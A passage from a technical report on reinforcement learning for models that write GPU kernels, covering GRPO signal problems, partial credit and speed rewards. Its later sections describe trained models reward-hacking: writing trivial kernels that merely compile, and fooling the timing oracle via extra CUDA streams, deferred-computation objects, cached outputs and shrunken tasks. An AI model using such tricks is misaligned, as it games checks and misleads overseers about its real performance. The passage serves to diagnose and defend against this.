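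These curriculum phases are based on code structure, which only roughly predicts what a particular model finds hard. Chen and colleagues measured difficulty directly by sampling their starting model on each operations research problem. They sorted the problems into four bands: never solved, solved up to 20% of the time, solved more often than that, and always solved. The two hardest bands supplied 58% of the warm-start examples. The third band, where a group of attempts is most likely to include both successes and failures, supplied 58% of the problems for the first stage of reinforcement learning. Problems the model never solves can still be useful in the warm start, because it provides worked solutions that the model doesn't have to find itself.

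Tasks can also be too easy. Baronio and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on easy kernel tasks, and its reward soon levelled off. They concluded that each batch should on average contain both easier and harder tasks, and trained Kevin on a mix of KernelBench Levels 1 and 2. One reason easy tasks lose their value is that at a 90% success rate, 43% of groups of eight give no signal, as the table above shows.

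### Larger groups and uneven budgets

Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 at p = 6% cuts the share of groups without a signal from 61% to 37%, but it also doubles the number of kernels per task. With 1,000 rollouts in total, groups of 8 give about 49 mixed groups and groups of 16 give about 39, while the model writes about 60 correct kernels either way. Larger groups make each task more likely to contribute a signal, which is most useful when tasks are scarce, as in KernelBench.

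The training method DAPO instead discards groups without a signal and samples new tasks until the batch is full. This prevents updates from shrinking, but filling a batch takes 1/(1 − P) times as many groups, where P is the probability that a group gives no signal. With groups of eight, that is 2.6 times as many at a 6% success rate, 13 times at 1% and 125 times at 0.1%. The model also learns nothing from the hard tasks that are discarded, and trains mostly on tasks it can already solve.

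*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces AERO, a method that gives failed tasks extra attempts. AERO has an average budget of 16 attempts per task and starts with eight on each. A task without a success gets two more at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out. With a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, 26% of problems had no correct answer, compared with 34% under GRPO. On ordinary programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 26.4% accuracy with AERO, compared with 23.8% for GRPO and 25.2% for DAPO.

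AERO also halved the total training compute in the mathematics experiments by leaving most of the uninformative answers out of the model update, which used about 4.6 answers per task instead of 16. Generating the answers took as much compute as before. The saving would probably be smaller for kernels, because the oracle would still have to compile and test every attempt.

*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses the next task to sample after every result. It keeps an estimate of each task's success rate and looks up the best choice in a table computed before training. In the paper's illustration, four questions share 16 rollouts. Two questions produce both a right and a wrong answer within two attempts and get no more, so the other two get five and seven. The method improved on the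 accuracy of standard GRPO in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, without using more rollouts. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 48.6%.

The datasets cover mathematics, logic and common sense, and the method would need changes for kernels. The number of table entries grows roughly as N^(2B) for N rollouts shared among B tasks. The four-question example needs about 4 billion entries, and eight tasks with 16 rollouts each would need far too many to compute. Choosing one rollout at a time would also leave GPUs idle, since a kernel can take minutes to write and test. Adding rollouts in small rounds, as AERO does, avoids both problems.

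### Stored successes and different baselines

If a model has solved a task before, the training program can use replay, which means saving that solution and inserting it when a later group fails completely. The stored solution replaces one failure and gets the large advantage of a lone success, +2.65 in a group of eight. Replay requires at least one earlier success, from the model or another source. The stored solution may also be one the current model would almost never write. GRPO's probability ratio is meant to account for such differences, so replay without a correction can distort the update.

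A different remedy changes the baseline, the number that GRPO subtracts from each score. If an all-fail group has a fixed baseline of 0.1 instead of its own average of 0, every failure gets an advantage of −0.1 and training pushes all of them down. Chen and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, the average effect is to increase the chance of at least one success in a group:

average update = c × gradient of [1 − (1 − p)^G]

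Here c is the baseline, and the gradient is the direction of change to the model that raises the bracketed probability fastest. Any single update is much less informative, because it lowers the probability of eight failed programs without indicating what the model should write instead, and most of the alternatives fail too.

AERO sets the baseline to (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2) for groups whose rollouts all fail or all pass. This baseline is also 0.1 after eight failures, but it falls to 0.056 after sixteen. When Zhang and colleagues added only this baseline to GRPO, average accuracy on mathematics rose from 31.8% to 32.2%.

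A leave-one-out baseline, which DR. KERNEL uses, does not solve the all-fail problem. It compares each rollout with the average of the others:

A = r − (average score of the other G − 1 rollouts)

If one kernel in eight passes, the leave-one-out formula gives it an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1. GRPO's average includes the kernel's own score, so before dividing by the standard deviation it gives 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. In a group of two with one pass, the values are 1 and 0.5. The leave-one-out formula removes this distortion, which depends on group size and matters if crashes or early stops shrink some groups. If all groups are the same size, the formula only multiplies every advantage by the same factor. If every rollout fails, each advantage is still 0 − 0 = 0.

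Chen and colleagues compared standard GRPO with three alternatives: replay, a fixed baseline, and a rule that moved attempts away from problems the model had fully solved the last time it saw them. All four runs had no warm start and lasted 200 updates. The table gives accuracy on 354 validation records, built from 177 operations research problems.

| Change to GRPO | Best accuracy | Accuracy after 200 updates | Average answer length in tokens |
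|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2,729 |
| Fewer attempts at solved problems | 49.2% | 48.9% | 2,129 |
| Replay | 49.7% | 42.7% | 3,118 |
| Fixed baseline | 47.2% | 44.4% | 6,247 |

None of the changes beat standard GRPO's best accuracy. Small differences in the table mean little, since the same starting model scored between 33.9% and 40.1% in repeated tests. Replay's late drop may have occurred because the model learned the stored solutions without learning a method that carries over to new problems. Late in training, 37.8% of its own attempts at a selected set of hard training problems succeeded, against 4.4% under standard GRPO, but it did no better on the validation problems. Under the fixed baseline, answers grew to more than twice the usual length, partly because the loss divided each answer's penalty by its length, so a longer failure received a smaller penalty per token.

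These results are weak evidence against using replay or a fixed baseline for kernels. The starting model already solved more than a third of the validation problems, and replay found an average of only 2.25 all-fail groups per batch of 32. The runs also scored different kinds of failure differently, so many groups without a correct answer still produced a signal. With a pass-or-fail reward and a kernel model at p = 6%, about 20 of 32 groups would need replay or a fixed baseline to produce a signal.

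A stored kernel can also go into the prompt as a starting point. Tehrani and colleagues built a search tool that usually returns a correct kernel for the same task, favouring faster ones. It returns nothing in 10% of cases, so that the model must start from scratch, and a faulty kernel with its error message in another 10%. They had not yet used the tool in training.

### Several turns with compiler feedback

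Many failed kernels are close to working. Baronio and colleagues first trained QwQ-32B on single attempts, and the reward levelled off after about 50 steps. Many of its kernels were one syntax or compilation fix away from success but earned 0. They then let the model see the oracle's results and try again. One step of Kevin's training works as follows:

1. The model starts 16 separate trajectories for each of eight tasks and writes up to four successive kernels in each.
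2. After each kernel, the next prompt includes the earlier kernels, the oracle's findings and a short summary of the model's reasoning. The full reasoning would fill 50,000 to 100,000 tokens within a few turns, so the program drops it.
3. Each turn becomes a separate training example. Its reward is its own score plus a discounted share of the scores that follow.
4. GRPO compares all 64 kernels for the same task with one another.

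With S for a kernel's score (0.3 plus the speedup if it is correct, otherwise 0), the reward for turn t is

R_t = S_t + 0.4 × S_(t+1) + 0.4² × S_(t+2) + …

Suppose the first two kernels in a trajectory fail, the third matches PyTorch's speed and the fourth is 1.5 times as fast. Their scores are 0, 0, 1.3 and 1.8, and their rewards are 0.32, 0.81, 2.02 and 1.80. The two failures earn some reward because they led to a working kernel. The third kernel earns more than the faster fourth because it also gets credit for the fourth. If all four kernels fail, all four rewards are 0.

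Baronio and colleagues also considered two simpler rules. One rewards each turn only for its own score, so an early draft gets no credit for leading to a good kernel. The other gives every turn the trajectory's best score, which ignores what each turn contributed. They also tested a discount of 0.8 and a version that uses the largest discounted later score instead of the sum. The sum with a discount of 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns, although it started lower on the first turn.

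Kevin trained for 40 steps on 180 KernelBench tasks from Levels 1 and 2. The test used the other 20 tasks from these levels and 80 new ones in the same style, with 16 trajectories of eight turns per task. In the table, a task or trajectory without a correct kernel has a speedup of 0.

| Model | Tasks solved, best of 16 | Trajectories with a correct kernel | Mean best speedup | Mean speedup per trajectory | Tasks at 1× or faster | Tasks at 1.5× or faster |
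|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, untrained | 56% | 11% | 0.53× | 0.08× | 23% | 10% |
| Single-turn training | 82% | 45% | 0.85× | 0.35× | 43% | 16% |
| Kevin, multi-turn training | 82% | 46% | 1.10× | 0.40× | 43% | 20% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 22% | 0.78× | 0.27× | 21% | 13% |

Multi-turn training raised the mean best speedup from 0.85 to 1.10, but it did not increase the share of tasks solved or the number on which the best kernel at least matched PyTorch. The gain came from larger speedups, including four more tasks out of 100 that reached at least 1.5 times PyTorch's speed. The model trained on single attempts was just as good as Kevin at using feedback during the test to write correct kernels.

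The benefit of multi-turn training also depended on having several turns at test time. When both models wrote 128 independent kernels per task, the single-turn model's kernels were slightly faster (0.70 against 0.65), while Kevin solved slightly more tasks (76% against 73%). When the 128 kernels were instead written in 16 trajectories of eight turns, both models did better on both measures. The untrained QwQ-32B also improved, so feedback is useful even to a model that hasn't been trained to use it.

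The comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback during training. Kevin's groups had 64 kernels per task and the single-turn run's had 16, so Kevin's were also less likely to contain only failed kernels. Each result appears to come from one training run.

Liu and colleagues found that multi-turn training clearly improved correctness. With three rounds of feedback at test time, their Triton model solved 33.2% of TritonBench-G tasks after training with three turns and a discount of 0.6, compared with 20.1% after training with one turn. In one of their training examples, a layer normalization inside a transformer decoder, the first kernel used an undefined variable and did not compile. The second compiled but gave wrong results when a row was longer than the block. A message then recommended several passes over the data, and the third kernel was correct and ran 9.13 times as fast as the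 PyTorch reference.

The difference between the two projects may come from their starting models. QwQ-32B had already been trained extensively in reasoning, so it could probably use an error message without being trained specifically to do so. The smaller Qwen3-8B may have had to learn how. This explanation is a guess, because the projects also differ in language, hardware, tasks and rewards.

With longer training, Kevin began to produce repetitive nonsense, first in the last turn and then in earlier ones. Baronio and colleagues noticed an early sign about 15 steps before the nonsense appeared. QwQ-32B normally begins its reasoning with "Okay," but the openings became erratic. A penalty for drifting from the original model slowed learning without preventing the nonsense. Limiting the size of each update and changing how the loss accounts for answer length delayed it until step 100.

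Multi-turn training can also leave the training hardware idle. Chen and colleagues trained agents to optimize kernels on Huawei's Ascend chips, where one trajectory can last hours. When they waited for complete trajectories, they could update the model only 4 times in 24 hours. They then trained on each kernel, along with the history that led to it, as soon as the oracle had tested and timed it. When they also lowered the penalties for failure and added a shared memory of useful findings, the system made 12 updates and the share of correct kernels rose from 39.4% to 49.1%. Faster updates alone did not produce faster kernels. Without the shared memory, 8 trajectories reached a 10% speedup, compared with 11 in the original run and 11 with the shared memory.

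### Choosing a remedy

No study has compared all these remedies on the same kernel tasks. Before training, though, a builder can find out which problem is present by having the starting model attempt a sample of the tasks many times, with all of the oracle's checks on. Without the checks for shortcuts, copies of the reference will pass and inflate the measured success rate, p.

The success rate p must be estimated separately for each task, which takes many attempts. A task with a true success rate of 17% still has a 5% chance of failing sixteen times in a row. With the same 5% threshold, 100 failures in a row put the upper limit on the success rate at about 3%. Applying the formula to each task's estimated p and averaging the results predicts the share of groups without a signal.

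If most groups will contain both successes and failures, standard GRPO is enough. If the average success rate seems reasonable but in many groups the attempts all succeed or all fail, the tasks are probably split between very easy and very hard ones. Choosing tasks with intermediate success rates takes almost no extra work once the rates have been measured. If there are too few such tasks, extra attempts can go to tasks with a success rate of a few percent, where a dozen or two attempts will often include a success.

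When the model's success rate p is below 1% on most tasks, drawing more samples quickly takes too much compute. At p = 0.1%, one success takes 1,000 attempts on average. The builder can test whether feedback helps by returning the error messages to the untrained model and measuring p again on the second and third attempts. If p rises sharply, multi-turn training can produce mixed groups without any new examples. If the model still cannot write valid code after seeing its errors, the builder needs to give it a warm start or switch to a stronger model.

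The measurements also need to be repeated during training, because a task's success rate changes. When a task succeeds 6% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 61% of groups, and those groups give no signal. As the success rate rises, nearly every group becomes useful for a while. By the time it reaches 90%, all eight attempts succeed in 43% of groups, which again give no signal.

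## Giving partial credit to failed kernels

With partial credit, a failed kernel earns some reward if it got further than other failures, usually by compiling. A group in which every kernel fails can then produce an update without extra attempts or easier tasks, because its scores can differ. But code that compiles is much easier to write than code that works, so the model may learn only to write code that compiles. Two kernel projects tried giving credit for compiling and reached opposite conclusions.

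### From CodeRL to kernels

The idea of partial credit comes from reinforcement learning on ordinary programs. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) describes a 2022 method that rewarded any code that compiled and penalized the rest. *CodeRL* (2022) went further and rewarded programs for passing unit tests. Its training made compilation errors less common but runtime errors more common.

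*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a reward of −1 for a compilation error, −0.6 for a runtime error, −0.3 for a failed test and +1 for passing every test. If a task had no tests, any program that compiled got +1, so even an empty program would get the maximum score from this part of the reward.

Only the gaps between scores matter under GRPO, so the minus signs make no difference. If a compilation error counts as 0 and a pass as 1, a failed test is worth 0.35. Cheng and colleagues give partly correct kernels a limited reward and allow positive scores only for kernels that are fully correct and follow the rules. Under GRPO, that restriction alone would not stop the model from learning to write partly correct kernels, because a kernel that scores −0.3 in a group with an average of −0.8 still gets a positive advantage.

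### Current schemes

Liu and colleagues, who built AMDKernelVault, add up separate rewards in their Triton training: 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for correct output and up to 1.5 for speed. Yang and colleagues use the fixed levels described earlier, from 0.05 for a kernel that fails to compile to 1.0 for a fast, correct one. But they score their hardware-design tasks as pass or fail, because they don't see compiling alone as evidence of progress towards the right behaviour. The same objection seems to apply to kernels.

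Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, train a model to write fast programs in six languages, including CUDA. They distinguish four kinds of failure:

- −0.05 if the reply contains no usable program
- 0 if the program does not compile
- 0.05 if it compiles but does not run successfully
- 0.10 if it runs but gives wrong output

A correct program earns at least 0.15, and up to 1.26 if it is as fast as an expert's.

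*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) bases the penalty for wrong output on the share of tests the kernel passed. A kernel that fails to compile scores −3, and one that compiles but gives wrong output scores −2 × (1 − pass rate). A kernel that passes four of five tests therefore scores −0.4.

The table compares these scores. Its last column rescales each scheme so that a kernel that doesn't compile gets 0 and a correct kernel that matches the baseline's speed gets 1.

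| Scheme | Does not compile | Runs, wrong output | Correct, same speed as baseline | Wrong output on a 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Execution-based Code Generation* | −1 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Jing and colleagues | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Mahmud and colleagues | −3 | −2 or higher, by pass rate | 0 | 0.33 or higher |

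Baronio and colleagues and Tehrani and colleagues give every failed kernel 0.

A pass rate is most informative when the tests differ. Mahmud and colleagues use at least five test cases per program, many of them for C programs from online programming contests. KernelBench's five random inputs all have the same shape, so a kernel with a wrong formula usually fails all five.

Their reward can also rank a wrong kernel above a correct one. A correct kernel that is much slower than the original sequential program scores −0.5 or less, while a kernel that passes only four of five tests scores −0.4. Their formula also adds a learned score for features of the code, such as its memory access pattern, even if the kernel fails.

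### Ranking instead of scoring

A trainer can avoid choosing these numbers by ranking the rollouts in a group. Li, Chen and Tang (2026), in *LEAP*, let the model correct a kernel over several turns and rank each rollout by how soon it succeeds. All rollouts that never succeed share the lowest rank, whether or not they compile. In a group of G, each rollout then scores

R = (number of rollouts ranked below it − number ranked above it) / (G − 1)

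and GRPO turns these scores into advantages as usual.

A late success scores higher on a harder task. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight succeeds on the first turn, two succeed on the second and five fail. Each second-turn success scores (5 − 1)/7, or +0.57. On an easier task, with five first-turn successes, two second-turn successes and one failure, each second-turn success scores −0.57. The model therefore has an incentive to repair its code on hard tasks and to succeed on the first turn on easy ones.

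With up to three turns, the model trained this way solved 80.8% of KernelBench's 250 tasks, compared with 79.2% for ordinary multi-turn GRPO. Both solved 70.0% on the first turn. The four-task gap may not come from ranking, because LEAP also skips the repair turns when most first attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Ranking does not help with all-fail groups, where every rollout ties and scores 0. This was probably a minor problem for Li and colleagues, whose model was first trained on CUDA examples and solved 66% of the tasks on the first attempt after ordinary GRPO training.

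### When a trivial kernel pays more

Suppose a model's genuine attempts compile 40% of the time and are correct 10% of the time. A trivial kernel, such as one that fills the output with zeros, always compiles and is never correct. If correct output earns 1.0 and compiling earns an additional credit c, the average rewards are

genuine attempt: 0.4 × c + 0.1

trivial kernel: c

The trivial kernel pays more once 0.6 × c exceeds 0.1, which happens when c is above about 0.167. With a credit of 0.4, it earns 0.40 and the average genuine attempt earns 0.26. For any model whose genuine attempts compile with probability q and are correct with probability p, the trivial kernel pays more if

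c > p / (1 − q)

The threshold does not depend on how many trivial kernels the model already writes. As trivial kernels become more common, they raise the group's average reward, but the average stays below c as long as some attempts are genuine. Training therefore keeps favouring trivial kernels until the genuine attempts improve. If genuine attempts improve to the point where 70% compile, a credit of 0.4 stops favouring trivial kernels once more than 12% of all genuine attempts are correct.

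A single group shows the same effect. Suppose one rollout is correct, three compile but give wrong output, and four fail to compile. With a credit of 0.4 for compiling, the scores are 1.4, 0.4 and 0, and the group's average is 0.325. The table shows each score minus that average, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Credit for compiling | Correct kernel | Each compile-only kernel | Each kernel that fails to compile |
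|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.1 | +0.925 | −0.075 | −0.175 |
| 0.2 | +0.975 | −0.025 | −0.225 |
| 0.4 | +1.075 | +0.075 | −0.325 |

With a credit of 0.4, training reinforces the three wrong kernels even though the group contains a correct one. In general, a kernel that only compiles gets a positive advantage if the credit multiplied by the number of rollouts that fail to compile exceeds the number of correct rollouts. Here 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is more than 1.

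This isn't always harmful. One of the three kernels may be correct except for a single bad index. Without partial credit, training discourages that kernel as strongly as one with a syntax error, as happened in Baronio and colleagues' single-attempt training. But a compiler cannot distinguish a nearly correct kernel from one that writes zeros, so both receive the same credit.

Extending LEAP's ranking to the failure stages would strengthen the incentive to write compile-only kernels. In the same group, each compile-only kernel would rank above four rollouts and below one, for a score of +0.43. Ranking ignores how much worse a wrong kernel is than a correct one, so the score has the same sign as it would with a credit of 1.0.

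### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO divides each of these differences by the group's standard deviation. In the example with a credit of 0.4, the advantages become +2.41, +0.17 and −0.73, so training still reinforces the same kernels. The division has a larger effect when no rollout is correct.

Suppose a share s of the group compiles and the rest does not. The average score is c × s and the standard deviation is c × √(s(1 − s)), so a compile-only kernel's advantage is

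A = (c − c × s) / (c × √(s(1 − s))) = √((1 − s)/s)

The credit c cancels out, so if three of eight rollouts compile, those three each get an advantage of +1.29 and the others each get −0.77, whether c is 0.4 or 0.004. If only one compiles, it gets +2.65, the same as a lone correct kernel under a pass-or-fail reward. Choosing a small credit as a precaution therefore gives no protection in groups where partial credit is the only signal.

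Without the division, the size of the credit matters. With Liu and colleagues' rewards, a lone compile-only kernel in a group of eight gets +0.35, while a lone correct kernel gets at least +1.225. An optimizer such as Adam, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, could reduce this difference if almost no group had a correct kernel for a long time.

The division also affects the small credits in Jing and colleagues' scheme. Suppose the correct kernel in the earlier group of eight earns the top score of 1.26, three others run but give wrong output (0.10 each), and four don't compile (0). After the division, each wrong-output kernel gets −0.23. If the correct kernel is instead no faster than the baseline, it earns 0.15, and each wrong-output kernel gets +0.75. The speed of the correct kernel therefore affects whether, and how strongly, training reinforces wrong output.

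Liu and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation because their training collapsed with it. They explain that early groups often contained nearly equal scores, so dividing by a tiny standard deviation turned small differences into large, unstable updates. The same thing can happen on easy tasks. If all eight kernels in a group are correct, and seven match the reference's speed while one is 5% faster, Liu and colleagues' formula gives the faster kernel a bonus of only 0.0019. Its advantage is 0.0016 without the division and 2.65 with it, even though a 5% difference may be timing noise.

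They also report that dropping the division raised typical advantages from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.5. This increase does not follow from the formula in general. When all scores are equal, the advantages are zero with or without the division, and when a few scores differ slightly, the division makes the advantages larger.

### Why two projects disagree

When Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels that compiled or ran, the model over-optimized for these steps and wrote kernels that only compiled. Liu and colleagues rate the influence of compile credit as "high" and report that it raised "usable gradient mass from near-zero to ~44%".

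| | Kevin (Baronio and colleagues) | AMDKernelVault (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Tests on models from 7 to 32 billion parameters | Qwen3-8B |
| Warm start on kernels | None reported | Yes |
| Language | CUDA | Triton |
| Size of the credit | Not reported | 0.4, with 1.0 more for correctness |
| Division by the standard deviation | Yes | No |
| Reported effect | Kernels that only compile | More rollouts with a learning signal |

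The two findings are compatible because Baronio and colleagues describe what the model learned to write, while Liu and colleagues describe how much of the training data produced an update. A group of trivial and broken kernels also produces an update, so a larger signal does not necessarily mean more correct kernels. Liu and colleagues do not define their measure or report the correctness of a model trained without partial credit. Their "near-zero" figure is also hard to reconcile with their own calculation for a 6% success rate, which leaves about 39% of groups with a signal under a pass-or-fail reward. Baronio and colleagues give no numbers for their experiment.

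Liu and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that their model did not settle for kernels that merely compiled. After the warm start, it wrote a kernel that compiled for 27.7% of TritonBench-G tasks within three rounds, and a correct one for 10.3%. The formula, applied roughly to these figures, gives a threshold of 0.14, so a credit of 0.4 should have made trivial kernels more rewarding than real attempts. After reinforcement learning, however, the figures were 67.9% and 33.2%. The share of tasks where the model got no further than compiling doubled from 17.4% to 34.7%, but correct solutions grew faster, from 37% to 49% of the tasks with a kernel that compiled.

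The warm start may be one reason, since GRPO can reinforce a trivial kernel only if the model writes one, and a model just trained on thousands of working kernels may rarely do so. The missing division may also have helped by keeping updates small for groups in which every kernel failed. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The size of the credit seems to matter less, since Liu and colleagues report that the model learned with either 0.2 or 0.4.

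Yang and colleagues kept the division, gave credit for compiling, and still trained a strong model. But they started from a much safer point, because Qwen3.6-27B already wrote kernels that compiled for 89% of KernelBench's Level 2 tasks and solved 28% of the tasks. Under their rewards, such a model would earn at least 0.27 on average for a genuine attempt. A trivial kernel would earn 0.2, or 0 if their checks for shortcuts caught it.

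### An ablation that does not settle it

Jing and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of partial credit. They trained Qwen3-32B with several versions of their reward, using the same data and random seed, and tested each model on 306 tasks, only 16 of which were CUDA tasks.

| Reward | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| No training | 11.1% |
| Full reward | 54.6% |
| Without the failure stages | 39.5% |
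| Without the bonus for beating the baseline | 40.5% |
| Without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% |
| Pass or fail only | 50.0% |

Removing the failure stages lowered performance by 15 points, but this is weak evidence for partial credit, because removing either of the two small speed bonuses lowered performance almost as much, and neither bonus affects a failed program. The pass-or-fail reward, which has no failure stages or speed terms, did much better than any of the three reduced versions. If the model needed the failure stages to learn correctness, the pass-or-fail run should have done poorly too. Differences between single runs may account for much of the pattern, and Jing and colleagues write that the results "cannot establish component necessity".

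The model trained with the pass-or-fail reward also learned to write kernels that compile, without any partial credit for compiling. Compilation and runtime failures fell from 225 of the 306 tasks to 60, compared with 90 under the full reward. But the starting model was correct 11.1% of the time. If all tasks were equally hard, about 61% of groups of eight attempts would include a correct kernel and so provide a training signal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

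### What a controlled test would need

A useful experiment would vary the credit and the division separately, because the division determines whether the size of the credit matters. The smallest version has four conditions: credit of 0 or 0.4, each with and without the division. All four would start from the same model and use the same tasks, oracle and number of rollouts. Running each condition with three random seeds gives 12 runs. Jing and colleagues' runs took between 543 and 597 GPU-hours each on NVIDIA A800s, so 12 runs of similar size would take about 7,000 GPU-hours. Testing every condition both with and without a warm start would double that.

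Dropping the division also changes the size of the updates. In the group with one correct and three compile-only kernels, the correct kernel's advantage falls from +2.41 to +1.075. The experimenters would have to tune the learning rate for each condition, or they could mistake the effect of smaller updates for an effect of the reward.

A test of partial credit would also need to report more than the final success rate. The most informative figures would be how often kernels compile, how often they are correct, and how many of those that compile but give wrong results are trivial. Identifying trivial kernels requires reading a sample of the code or running the kernels on different inputs to see whether the output changes. A drop in the share of groups where every kernel fails would count as success only if correctness on unseen tasks also rose.

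### Setting, capping and withdrawing the credit

Until someone runs such a test, a builder can at least avoid the failures that follow from the formulas. Before training, they can measure how often the model's kernels compile (q) and how often they are correct (p), then keep the credit below p/(1 − q). If 20% compile and 1% are correct, the limit is 0.0125. A credit this small works as intended only if the training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or divides by a fixed number instead.

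On tasks the model never solves, p is 0 and any positive credit, however small, favours the trivial kernel. These are also the tasks where partial credit would be most useful. Instead of reducing the credit, the builder can make it harder to earn. The oracle could require that the kernel runs without an error, returns the right shape, gives different outputs for different inputs and passes the checks for shortcuts. A kernel that writes zeros would then earn nothing. A model could still find simple code that meets these conditions, but it would have to learn more about writing kernels to do so.

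Partial credit should always be lower than the lowest reward for a correct kernel. Jing and colleagues guarantee this by giving correct programs at least 0.15, while Mahmud and colleagues' formula allows the overlap described above.

With several turns, the limit has to hold for the whole trajectory. Liu and colleagues add up the rewards from three turns, weighted by 1, 0.6 and 0.36. A trajectory that compiles three times but never works therefore scores 0.4 × 1.96 = 0.78. One that fails to compile twice and then produces a correct kernel at the reference's speed scores 0.36 × 1.4 = 0.50. The successful trajectory scores higher only if its kernel runs more than about 2.7 times as fast as the reference. Giving the compile credit only once per trajectory would reduce the first total to 0.40, below the successful trajectory's 0.50. Kevin's discounted reward avoids the problem by giving a failed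 draft credit only if a correct kernel follows it.

The builder can give partial credit only in groups where no rollout is correct. In the earlier group with one correct kernel, the three kernels that only compile would then get −0.125 instead of +0.075. However, a near miss in a group with a correct kernel would again count the same as a syntax error. Once most groups contain both successes and failures, the builder can remove partial credit altogether.

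If the compile rate keeps rising while correctness stays flat, the builder should remove the credit for compiling sooner and read some of the kernels that compile but fail the tests. The model is unlikely to stop producing kernels that compile, because a kernel must compile to be correct.

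## Adding speed to the reward

A reward based only on correctness is the same for fast and slow kernels, so it gives the model no incentive to optimize. Adding the measured speedup to the reward creates that incentive, but run times are noisy, a program can make its measured time misleadingly short, and a model can earn most of the speed reward without making anything faster.

### Timing a kernel

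The CPU launches a kernel and doesn't wait for the GPU to finish it, so a test that reads the CPU's clock before and after the launch may measure only the launch. To time the kernel, the oracle places a marker called a CUDA event in the GPU's queue before the kernel and another after it. It then waits for the GPU to reach the second event and subtracts the first time from the second.

The oracle excludes the first few warm-up runs from the timing because Triton compiles a kernel at its first launch, libraries initialize, and the GPU may not yet have reached its normal clock speed. It then times several more runs and takes their mean or median. Woo and colleagues average 10 runs, while Mahmud and colleagues use 5.

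Repeated runs also leave data in the GPU's cache. If the inputs fit, later runs read them from there instead of from the slower global memory, and the kernel appears faster than it would be in an application where other kernels run in between. The oracle can overwrite the cache before each run to prevent this.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, describe a much more elaborate procedure. They trained a model to speed up CUDA code and found that run times for the same code varied enough to disturb the training. Their oracle works as follows:

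1. It reserves a whole GPU for each kernel.
2. In every round it runs both the reference and the kernel, in random order, so that neither always benefits from a warm GPU.
3. It repeats this for 30 minutes, which gives between tens of thousands and a million rounds.
4. It sorts the measured speedups into seven buckets and averages each. If the variance between buckets exceeds 0.005, it discards the measurement. Otherwise it takes the median of the seven averages.
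5. It cuts the result to two decimals, leaning towards 1, so 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00.
6. If the speedup is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, it repeats the measurement on another GPU of the same type and accepts the result only if the two differ by less than 10%.

Few projects would have enough compute for this. DR. KERNEL's training run involved up to 230,400 evaluations, and at 30 minutes each, timing alone could take 115,200 GPU-hours. A shorter measurement can distinguish a kernel that runs at half the reference's speed from one that runs at twice its speed. It fails when all the kernels in a group are about equally fast, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the advantages from timing noise as large as those from real speed differences.

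### Deceiving the clock

Repeating a measurement does not help if the program has moved its work out of the measured interval. Li and colleagues found that their model learned several ways to do this.

The most common shortcut used streams, which are separate queues of GPU work that can run at the same time. KernelBench recorded its start and end events on the main stream. The model wrote programs that created extra streams and ran their computation there, so the end event fired before the work finished. The output was correct by the time the oracle compared it. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 programs used this shortcut, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Changing the prompt did not stop it, so Li and colleagues had to change the timing code to make the main stream wait for all the others before recording the end event.

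The current version of *CUDA-L1* reports a mean speedup of 3.12x on an NVIDIA A100 and a median of 1.42x. A few large speedups raise the mean, and the largest, 120x, adds 0.48 to it on its own. A quarter of the tasks sped up by 17% or less.

GitHub users found a second shortcut, which postpones the computation. The program returns an object that looks like a tensor but only stores the two input matrices. The multiplication happens after timing has ended, when the correctness test reads the values. The repaired oracle now checks, before timing ends, that the output is an ordinary PyTorch tensor on the right device with its own memory.

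A third kind of program caches its results. It stores each output under the memory address of the input and, when another input arrives at that address, returns the stored output without computing anything. Such a program should fail a test that puts new values at the old address, but in a few cases the old output was within the tolerance of the correct one. An oracle can make caching harder to exploit by changing the input values between timed runs and checking some of the outputs from those runs.

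The model also learned to shrink the task, for example by reducing the batch size. The prompt now forbids both shrinking the task and caching, but the oracle still needs to enforce these rules.

Li and colleagues added two general defences. When the reward jumps, a second language model checks the code for a shortcut. Its prompt includes the three most similar cases from a growing database of known shortcuts. They also limit how much a sudden high score can count. Because the check runs only when the reward jumps, it could miss a shortcut that gains only 20%.

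### Checking a speedup against the hardware

Some speedups are physically impossible, and the oracle can reject them without knowing how the program achieved them. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100:

- The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. At the chip's peak of 990 trillion per second, this needs at least 0.138 milliseconds.
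- Reading both inputs and writing the output moves about 100 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this needs about 0.03 milliseconds.

The two can overlap, so the larger figure is the limit. A kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds has not done the work. A result very close to the limit is also suspicious, because the estimate assumes perfect use of the chip and no launch overhead.

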